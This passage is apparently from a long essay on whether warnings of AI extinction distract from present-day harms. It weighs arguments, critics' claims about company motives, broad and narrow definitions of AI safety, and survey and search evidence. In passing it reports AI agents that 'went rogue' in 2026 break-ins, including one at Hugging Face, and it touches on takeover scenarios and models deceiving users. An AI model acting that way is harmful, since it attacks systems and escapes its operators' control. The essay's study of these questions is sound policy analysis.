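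*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* collects versions of this argument from the media and puts them into logical form. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

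The paper, which has seven co-writers, including one who works at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the first premise. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that ChatGPT probably explains both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did attract investment, some of it could pay for work on present-day harms. The paper adds that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were academics and others without the executives' interests.

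These replies matter less if the argument drops hype and investment altogether. A simpler version is:

1. Public attention, research funding and legislators' time are limited.
2. Warnings of extinction use up some of them.
3. Much of what the warnings use would otherwise have gone to present-day harms.
4. Therefore the warnings leave less for present-day harms.

Richards and colleagues supply the first premise when they write that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot consider every risk at once. The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 hearings a year, four of them on biased software and online fraud, and warnings of extinction persuade it to hold five on superintelligence. The warnings distract it from present-day harms only if it cancels those four to make room. It might instead cancel hearings on broadband prices, meet more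 often, or even add a hearing on fraud because its members have become interested in AI. Researchers have run experiments on which of these usually happens.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that anyone should stop warning about extinction, because diverting attention from a smaller problem is reasonable if the larger danger is real. The distraction argument therefore depends partly on the argument about evidence. Anyone who thinks a rogue AI is a fantasy can treat any loss of attention as waste, but Mollick takes both present-day harms and extinction seriously, so he needs some view of how much attention each deserves.

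Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising extinction may get in the way of work on known harms, but not the reverse. That is hard to reconcile with limited attention, since time spent on biased software can't also be spent on superintelligence. Their claim makes sense only if work on present-day harms also lowers the risk of extinction. They think it does, for example because people who can resist today's scams will be harder for any AI to manipulate.

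Another argument is that measures against future risks can worsen present-day harms. Regulators who fear a runaway AI might restrict the open release of models and training data. This could stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help large companies keep a monopoly. The conflict would remain even if legislators had unlimited time to address both kinds of harm. This makes it a stronger objection to particular laws than the argument that future risks distract from present ones, but it doesn't apply to a rule that serves both aims, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

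People who worry about future systems also reply that more capable AI would make many of today's harms worse. This is true mainly of harms that AI causes when it works. Better voice cloning makes fraud easier, and better face recognition lets a government track more people. Harms from mistakes may shrink, because a more accurate system should cause fewer wrongful arrests, though an unfair system could also spread to more places.

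The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives an extreme example of harm from AI that does what people want. It cites the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Other software tracked the targets so that the army could bomb them in their homes, usually at night when their families were there. The article argues that fear of AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about fully obedient AI.

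The argument that present harms will grow makes the choice between present and future less sharp, because limiting AI surveillance today also prepares for a more powerful version of it. But it doesn't support giving attention to an AI takeover in particular. If the main danger is larger versions of today's harms, people who already work on those harms are well placed to deal with it.

### Whether the companies mean what they say

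Mollick's argument is about the effects of the warnings and does not depend on whether the people giving them are honest. Many critics also make a claim about motives. Timnit Gebru told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". In her view, they are lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies are in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

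The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks it is plainly false that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present-day harms, or to win regulation that shuts out competitors. He answers all three claims in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

He argues first that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

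Second, the executives worried about the risk from superintelligence before they had companies. Amodei debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped competing organisations would cooperate on safety, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body similar to NATO. Alexander also thinks a corporate plot to frighten the public would be very foolish.

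Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, which they would be unlikely to do if they were running a fear campaign. But a company that wanted only its executives to speak on the subject would also discourage its staff from doing so.

Alexander's evidence is strong against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell shares, but weaker against Gebru's account, because she does not say the fear is new. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she says she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every human. She takes the message to be that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the technology, and that anyone else will bring an apocalypse. A founder who had sincerely feared superintelligence since 2013 and then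 decided to build it himself would fit that description well. The 2017 proposal for a coalition is some evidence against her account, since people who trust only themselves don't usually want to share control.

Part of Gebru's account is also hard to test. She links the recent warnings to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, then says the companies are now using the danger as an excuse not to sell them, so the motive she describes would fit either decision.

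None of Alexander's evidence addresses the claim about effects. Richards and colleagues write that most researchers who raise the alarm are probably sincere and have not considered the consequences. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says warnings of extinction may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* also notes that few people consider the possibility that the warnings are sincere but wrong and counterproductive.

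Money can influence people on the other side too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If a financial stake is a reason to doubt warnings, the same doubt applies to reassurances like his and the one from a Google vice president in Noema.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

Whatever the executives believe, they have a lot of influence over which dangers the public hears about. In *AI Could Be Dangerous. I Am Just As Wary Of The Tech CEOs*, Adam Kinzinger takes Coxon's warning seriously but finds it striking that Amodei published an essay within days calling for a slowdown and new rules, and that Altman and Musk, his fiercest rivals, agreed with him within another day. Kinzinger objects that the people framing the debate have the most money at stake in its outcome, though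 he does not claim that anyone staged these events.

Some of what they agreed to was not binding. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that several of them signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September. Bender and Hanna had called similar promises from 2023 "toothless".

It is less clear that the companies profit from the fear. On NPR, the academic Thomas Dekeyser said that the story of an all-powerful technology helps companies that need enormous investment. NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic gives the network money. But fear can also hurt the companies and their investors. Kinzinger traces much of the backlash against data centres to Altman's own predictions, and Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

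Critics in this dispute often use the term "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Nation quotes David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Donald Trump, accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve this. The magazine explains his charge as a claim that the big companies want regulation that gives them a permanent cartel. Gebru uses the same term to complain that companies want to police themselves and avoid existing laws. Her complaint would lead a government to enforce more rules, whereas Sacks's might lead it to pass fewer.

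Capture can also happen without anyone planning it. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo wrote that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how capture might defeat that purpose. His concern is close to what critics outside the community fear, though it is not about present-day harms.

Talk of rogue machines can also shift blame away from the companies that make them. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence "the ultimate accountability sink", because the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do. Dekeyser made much the same point about the summer's break-ins, since a company had created the conditions in which its agents went rogue. This is a sound objection to talk that leaves out the companies' responsibility, but people who fear extinction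 can still blame the companies, as Coxon did when naming OpenAI and Anthropic.

In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says that low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others already face threats to their existence that AI systems help to create. She argues that acting only when the danger includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that earlier victims did not matter. This is a powerful point against anyone who ignores those victims, but it has less force against someone who counts every life equally and still concludes that extinction is worse, because the people Whittaker lists would die too.

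### Refusing to share a name

In November 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, said that AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Many people concerned with present-day harms applauded, but Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, advised them to resist the label "AI safety". In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) agreed that AI should be safe and that combining the two groups was clever politics, but he worried that "safety" would reduce questions of power to questions of procedure.

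He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American prisons. In the 1940s the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers set out to modernise the police, and over time they could ask only whether the state had arrested and imprisoned each person fairly.

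Chen fears that AI policy will go the same way. A company that watches its warehouse workers all day could pass an audit showing that its software is equally accurate for everyone. The workers' real complaint, that the company should not watch them like this at all, would have no place in the audit. The comparison with policing is loose, and audits can lead to tougher rules. But the comparison explains why someone could care about the harms of AI and not want them in a field called AI safety.

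Bender also rejects the idea that the two groups belong together. Journalists had asked her about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a blog post quoted by OODA Loop, she objected that the word implies they were once one group that later split, which she calls ahistorical. Albergotti's account of two separate fields supports her.

Bender and Yudkowsky nearly agree on this point, since both want separate names for the two projects, but they disagree about which one deserves the public's attention. Yudkowsky suspected bias researchers of taking over the word "safety", but Chen was urging people on that side not to use it.

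Not everyone who puts present-day harms first wants this separation. Alondra Nelson preferred a broad definition of safety, and Richards and colleagues regretted what they called a schism. They noted that leading AI ethicists had signed neither the pause letter nor the statement on extinction, and they criticised many in AI ethics for dismissing progress in AI altogether. Some AI ethicists would not want to post on an AI safety forum, so their absence from one may have nothing to do with its moderators.

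## The case for one field that covers both

Alondra Nelson liked a broad definition of AI safety partly because she thought both political parties could support it. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar definition by asking what the concept is for. They conclude that AI safety should include every attempt to reduce harm from AI, and that people who study bias and those who study extinction should publish in the same places and advise the same governments.

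### A definition based on harm

Under the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. This includes both work to stop hiring software from marking down women and work to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't apply it in practice. They see researchers following a rival definition, the Catastrophic Conception, which says that AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. One of their examples is the AI Alignment Forum, whose founders put averting catastrophe first. That is weak evidence, since a specialist site can have a narrow purpose without claiming that nothing else is AI safety. They also oppose any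 separate discipline for existential risk from AI, whatever it is called, so they disagree with Yudkowsky, who wants to give the two projects different names.

Their descriptive argument is about what holds the existing field together:

1. A good definition should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs to one field.
2. Most of the technical research consists of experiments on today's models. Researchers study, for example, how to train a model with human feedback, or what happens inside it.
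3. These methods have no special connection with catastrophe. A tool for looking inside a model might show why it rates women's CVs lower, or whether it is deceiving its users.
4. The Catastrophic Conception therefore excludes much of this research arbitrarily, while the aim of reducing harm covers all of it.

They add that the same thing leads a chatbot to produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs, namely the text it learned from.

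A supporter of a narrow scope could answer that experiments on today's models count as AI safety when they help with future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this requires the extra assumption that lessons from current systems will carry over. Two teams could also run nearly the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future AI would be doing AI safety. But any definition based on aims will treat some identical experiments differently, including Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own. If one team makes a model more reliable to prevent injuries and another does so to sell more copies, only the first team's work would count as AI safety under their definition, because only that team aims to reduce harm.

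Harding and Kirk-Giannini's normative argument is that a research community that considers only catastrophic harm from future systems would likely prevent less harm overall. They compare it with a community that chooses projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and whose experts advise governments according to how much they know about preventing harm. The narrower community automatically gives work on present-day harms a low priority and leaves out the people who understand them. They object on similar grounds to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude both proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether an AI would seek power.

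Some readers will worry that a broader community would pay less attention to extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on extinction risk would lose only its automatic priority. The community would still put that work first if it reduced harm the most, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The broader community does better partly because it is assumed to pick projects on merit, and a new definition won't make real funders do that. The comparison also seems to assume that nobody else would work on the harms that the narrower community ignores. Present-day harms already have their own researchers and advocates, so a narrow AI safety field might leave the people they protect only slightly worse off.

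The argument is more convincing when applied to expert advice. A minister who wants to know about the dangers of AI will probably consult "AI safety experts". If that phrase means only people who study extinction, the minister may not hear about present-day harms, such as those from hiring software.

Even under this broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, questions about power and legitimacy, or about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, mostly fall outside AI safety because they aren't mainly about reducing harm. This concedes part of Brian Chen's objection. Warehouse workers' complaint that constant monitoring makes them ill belongs to AI safety, but a complaint that their employer has no right to monitor them may not. Another field could take up the second complaint, since a project can belong to several fields at once, but only if such fields still exist and governments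 still listen to them.

### The caricature of two camps

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) rejects the picture of two hostile camps with nothing in common, a picture that makes a single field easier to oppose. The paper capitalises "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes. Ethics supposedly cares about social harms that AI causes now, blames society for them and dismisses recent progress in AI as hype. Alignment supposedly cares about extinction in the long run, sees it as a technical problem and believes the hype. Because the subject was sensitive, Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had commented on the work.

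Bristow and colleagues, like Häggström, think "long term" is a poor name for dangers that may be close. They also object to "near term", because they expect bias and discrimination to be around for the foreseeable future.

According to Bristow and colleagues, both groups are concerned about competition between companies, weak accountability and the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. The caricature is therefore also wrong to blame society for one set of harms and technology for the other. For example, the maker of the hiring software might have rushed it out to beat a rival, no law might have required a test for bias, and the software might have learned a pattern that nobody asked for.

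If the causes overlap, some of the remedies should too. Bristow and colleagues find that both groups want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals, such as assessing a system's impact in advance. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) mention an earlier suggestion that the two sides cooperate on algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI, even if they agree on little else.

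Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement is real. People close to the Alignment stereotype think that developers will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while people close to the Ethics stereotype think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also tend to have different values. The first group wants to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and the second gives priority to those who are worst off. Many others fit neither stereotype, including open-source developers and people in poorer countries.

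All this shows that the people involved don't fit well into two camps, but not that they should form one field, because a subject with a dozen different groups might need several. Bristow and colleagues suggest that an institution should take on the full range of concerns but give them to different teams. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A merged team would find it easier to notice when two problems have the same cause. But if it had only a week to test a new model, it might spend the whole week on bioweapons and never test for bias, whereas a separate team would have kept time for bias.

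### How present-day harms could build up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers people who care mainly about extinction a reason to study present-day harms. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider as "existentially serious" as his own. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh argues that some of the harms Gebru studies could lead to the outcome Hinton fears.

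In the usual story, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

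An electricity grid shows how this can happen. When one power station fails, the others have to carry its load. Few people notice if the others have capacity to spare, but if they are already close to their limits, another station fails and the rest have even more to carry. The same initial failure can have either result, depending on how weak the grid was beforehand. Kasirzadeh thinks that economic, political and military systems also depend on one another, and that AI could weaken them in this way.

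She imagines the world in 2040. AI-generated fakes have become so common that people can no longer agree on what is true or be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals hijack badly protected household devices to attack power grids and communications. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. When citizens resist, governments watch them more closely, which weakens democracy further. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them.

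Suppose an attack then cuts off power in several large cities. In a healthier society, most people would follow official instructions while engineers repaired the grid. In this one, many think the emergency broadcast is fake, millions have no savings to live on, and few trust the government enough to accept rationing. Riots delay the repairs, and the disruption spreads to everything that depends on electricity.

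Each link in this chain is plausible, and smaller versions of several already exist. The claim that society could never recover is doubtful, because countries have rebuilt after wars and famines that killed a large part of their population. The collapse would probably be permanent only if it led to something worse, such as a nuclear war, the release of an engineered disease or a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. Otherwise the catastrophe would not be existential, but its scale should still interest most people who want AI safety to have a narrow scope.

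Accumulative risk brings only some present-day harms into the field. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks from AI have existential implications, and her scenario concentrates on those that could damage whole systems. Mass surveillance clearly qualifies, but hiring software that marks down women qualifies only if such unfairness destroys people's trust in institutions. Some people who put present-day harms first would also dislike this reason for studying them, because a wrongful arrest is bad for the person arrested whether or not it adds to existential risk. The Safety Conception avoids this objection because it counts the arrest as a harm in itself.

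### What 383 papers on AI safety were about

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which examines what AI safety researchers publish, lists three drawbacks of tying the field closely to existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that AI safety is only about extreme scenarios, and make people who don't believe predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

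To test how well the existential picture fits, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large academic databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

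Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, or errors and unusual cases in the data. A typical problem is how to keep an image classifier accurate when some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. The next largest groups dealt with poor monitoring of AI systems and with mistakes in specifying what a system should do. Papers that directly discussed extinction were in the smallest group. They conclude that AI safety research grew naturally out of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technology.

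The search method affects this result. "Robust" is a common word in papers about classifiers and noisy data, so searching for it was bound to bring in many of them. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and includes few papers that had not been peer reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. They finished searching on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth in the field.

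The review shows that a lot of what is called safety research has little to do with extinction. It is much weaker evidence that AI ethics belongs in the same field, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not search for words such as "fairness" or "bias". Most of what they found is reliability engineering, which neither side of the dispute discusses much.

### What to fund first

In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh writes that a credible safety agenda should keep unlikely catastrophes in view but give more prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. Someone could accept her broad view of the field and still want to give catastrophes more prominence. A common objection to a broad definition is that it includes both hiring software and superintelligence but doesn't help a funder choose between them.

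No definition of a field can settle its priorities. Medicine includes both influenza and cancer, but that doesn't determine how to divide the budget between them. Under the narrow definition, a funder who cares only about preventing extinction still has to choose between studying how models work internally and limiting what they can do. The narrow definition does offer protection, because if "AI safety" covers everything, a government could spend its whole safety budget on filters for offensive language and claim to have dealt with the subject.

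Sætra and Danaher suggest that both sides borrow a method from companies, which routinely prepare for very different dangers at once. Companies place each risk on a grid according to how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In Sætra and Danaher's illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but would have an enormous impact, while discrimination by AI systems is almost certain but less destructive. They suggest that effort should be proportionate to the risk and reflect how much its control could be improved. They compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may no longer be viable.

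The grid would show whether two people disagree about how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be or what anyone can do about it, but it won't produce agreement by itself. Hinton and Bender would put runaway AI in different squares, and Sætra and Danaher describe their own placements as hypothetical. They also admit that some critics would refuse to take part. Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present-day harms, and some critics think that even putting extinction on the grid takes the idea too seriously.

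A related complaint is that a broad definition makes the word "safety" useless. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched the word to include "pretty much all values under the sun". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares today's usage with that of safety engineers, who traditionally dealt with harm to health, property and the environment. It counts both systemic injustice and existential risk as later additions. Existential risk is included because it covers the loss of human control over the future as well as extinction, which would already count as harm to health.

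Fearnley and Habli think the broader meaning could make some safety work clearer. In industries such as nuclear power, a company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. If "safe" can refer to many kinds of harm, the company has to say which harms it has considered and for whom it has reduced them. A company that makes hiring software could no longer call the software safe merely because it can't injure anyone.

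### When the two aims conflict

To prevent an AI catastrophe, a government might license only three companies to train the most powerful models. With fewer competitors, each company would have less reason to skip safety tests in order to release a model first, and inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch. But the three companies would gain great power over workers, customers and the flow of information, which is one of the things critics of present-day AI fear most. Bristow and colleagues also record this worry about regulation, and it resembles David Sacks's complaint about a cartel.

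Breaking up a dominant company has the opposite effect. If a competition authority split one leading AI company into four, no single firm would have as much power, but the four would race each other. Privacy raises a similar problem. An AI company that scans conversations can catch a customer trying to make a biological weapon, but it can also read what millions of other people say in private.

Putting the two aims in separate fields would not remove the conflict in these examples, because concentrated power is also a catastrophic risk. Three companies, or a government that controlled them, might use advanced AI to take power permanently. Someone who cared only about catastrophe would still have to weigh the danger of a race against the danger of a monopoly.

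People who take both aims seriously can also look for ways to reduce the conflict between them. Licences could expire after a few years and require companies to admit outside auditors and accept liability for the harm their products do. Scanning could be limited to a few dangerous subjects. These conditions would not remove every conflict, since each auditor with access to a powerful model is one more person who might leak it. But a group has little reason to propose privacy rules if it thinks only about extinction, or to worry about how many companies are racing if it thinks only about monopoly.

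### One definition, one budget or one forum

"One field" can simply mean that people use "AI safety" for all work that aims to reduce harm from AI. Most of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument supports one field in this sense, which would require fairly little change. Researchers could keep their specialities and their separate funders, and a minister who asked for safety experts would hear from more than one kind of expert.

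Sharing a budget is a much bigger step, because every project would then compete for the same money. If a committee funded whatever seemed likely to save the most lives, a tiny change in one guess could decide where all the money went, as in the earlier comparison between extinction research and the hospital programme. Reserving some money for each aim therefore seems wiser. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's ideal community would rank all projects together, but they ask funders only to be open to research that doesn't mention catastrophe.

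When all of this work shares a forum, the same people read and judge it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want conferences and journals to work this way, and would create new ones if the existing ones can't accommodate all of the work. But their definition doesn't require every website to accept all AI safety work. The moderators of the AI Alignment Forum could agree that a post about biased hiring software is AI safety and still reject it because their readers come for something more specific.

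## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms

A broad definition of AI safety doesn't answer the distraction argument, because people who share a field can still compete for attention. Warnings of catastrophe could draw attention away from present harms in at least four ways. Someone who reads about extinction might worry less about fraud. A newspaper might print fewer stories about biased software. A foundation might stop funding groups that investigate such software, and a legislature might drop a bill on it to make time for one on superintelligence. Any of these could happen without the others, so the public could keep worrying about fraud while funders and legislators turned to other problems.

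Experiments so far have measured only individuals' concern. The evidence on news coverage, money and regulation is mostly counts and examples, many from 2023.

### What individuals worry about

The largest test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited them through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

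Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's present-day dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in the answers would come from the content and not the writing.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Not every experiment included all three questions.

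The extinction headlines had a modest effect on what people thought about extinction. Those who read them rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. To test the distraction argument, Hoes and Gilardi looked at how the same readers rated present-day harms:

| Rating of present-day harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
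| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

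A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upward.

Six of the seven effects are increases, though only the one from the first experiment is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance. On its own, it would be decent evidence for the distraction argument, because people who had just read about extinction might well think job losses mattered less by comparison. But the larger third experiment found a slight rise, and a rough calculation from its P value suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat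 of the second, since its participants rated every statement rather than only one of each kind.

In a press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich summarized the results as showing that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. More precisely, participants rated present-day harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. The scale stopped at 10, so participants could not rate extinction as thousands of times worse than a wave of redundancies. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what people would want a government to do first.

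Participants also answered soon after reading only five headlines, and months of alarming news might affect people differently. The ratings didn't make them choose between risks, since anyone could give both extinction and fraud a 9, whereas the distraction argument is about things in limited supply. Some of the experiments also asked for rankings or offered a petition to sign, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. Finally, the control group read nothing. An editor who prints a story about extinction usually leaves out another story, so comparing its readers with people who read about present-day harms would be more realistic.

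A much smaller survey, run as a project for a course on AI safety, had similar results. It asked 82 people about AI safety and about bias in AI, in different orders. Those who answered about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it (β = .23, a modest effect if the figure is in standard deviations, as is usual). Asking about bias first did not lower concern about safety either.

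That result is weak. The survey compared the two orders on three outcomes and in both directions, which makes at least six tests. With six independent tests, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about one in four. With 82 people, the survey could also have missed a moderate fall in concern. A question about AI safety is much milder than a warning that everyone may die.

The public received a much stronger warning in September 2026. According to figures from the pollster David Shor, reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, AI's importance to American voters rose as much in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same polling, 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought it was likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.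 Shor had no control group, so we can't know how those voters would have answered without Coxon's warning, but most still expected job losses after the most widely read warning so far.

### What people look up and what the news covers

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and considered himself closer to the people who worry about catastrophe, noticed that both sides were asserting the distraction argument or its opposite without evidence. He looked for evidence, starting with Google searches from January 2022 onward. Interest in existential risk had jumped in the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out. If that interest displaced other concerns, searches for those concerns should have fallen.

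The warnings of catastrophe mostly hadn't drawn attention away from present harms. From the months before that spring to the months after, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1 standard deviation and those for "algorithmic bias" by half of one, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by half. Several prominent critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

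Total interest in AI was growing at the time, so Grunewald tried to remove its influence with a statistical model. In that model, a rise of 1 standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing else pushed two topics up or down together, which Grunewald admitted was false. For example, a lawsuit by novelists against an AI company could have led people to look up copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news. Searches about copyright also grew more than those about any other topic he listed, so any attention they lost to extinction did not stop their growth.

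Later search data suggest that for most of this period extinction competed only weakly with present harms for public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the statement and the British summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through all three events and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

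Most warnings by people who left AI companies also reached too small an audience to have drawn much attention away from present harms. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's complaint about safety when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

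The evidence about news coverage, as opposed to views and searches, is mainly impressions. In October 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, wrote that Coxon's resignation drew vastly more attention than the summer's break-ins by AI agents. They thought the media favour stories about extinction over better-grounded concerns. Hacks are in the news every day, and the break-ins did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is easy to feel strongly about, and the public had just learned that some executives feared it and were racing to build the technology anyway. Many people in AI safety were also frustrated that nobody had noticed the break-ins, and were eager to talk to journalists as soon as they had a story.

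This plausibly explains why one story did better than another, but it does not show that one displaced the other. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his resignation cannot have taken space from the first reports of the break-in. The resignation may even have revived the subject. Texas Public Radio, for instance, described the break-ins in its guide to the factions, which it published because of the argument Coxon had set off. Testing whether news of the resignation crowded out coverage of present-day harms would require counting stories about wrongful arrests, fraud or hiring software before and after it, and nobody appears to have done so.

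### Grants and donors

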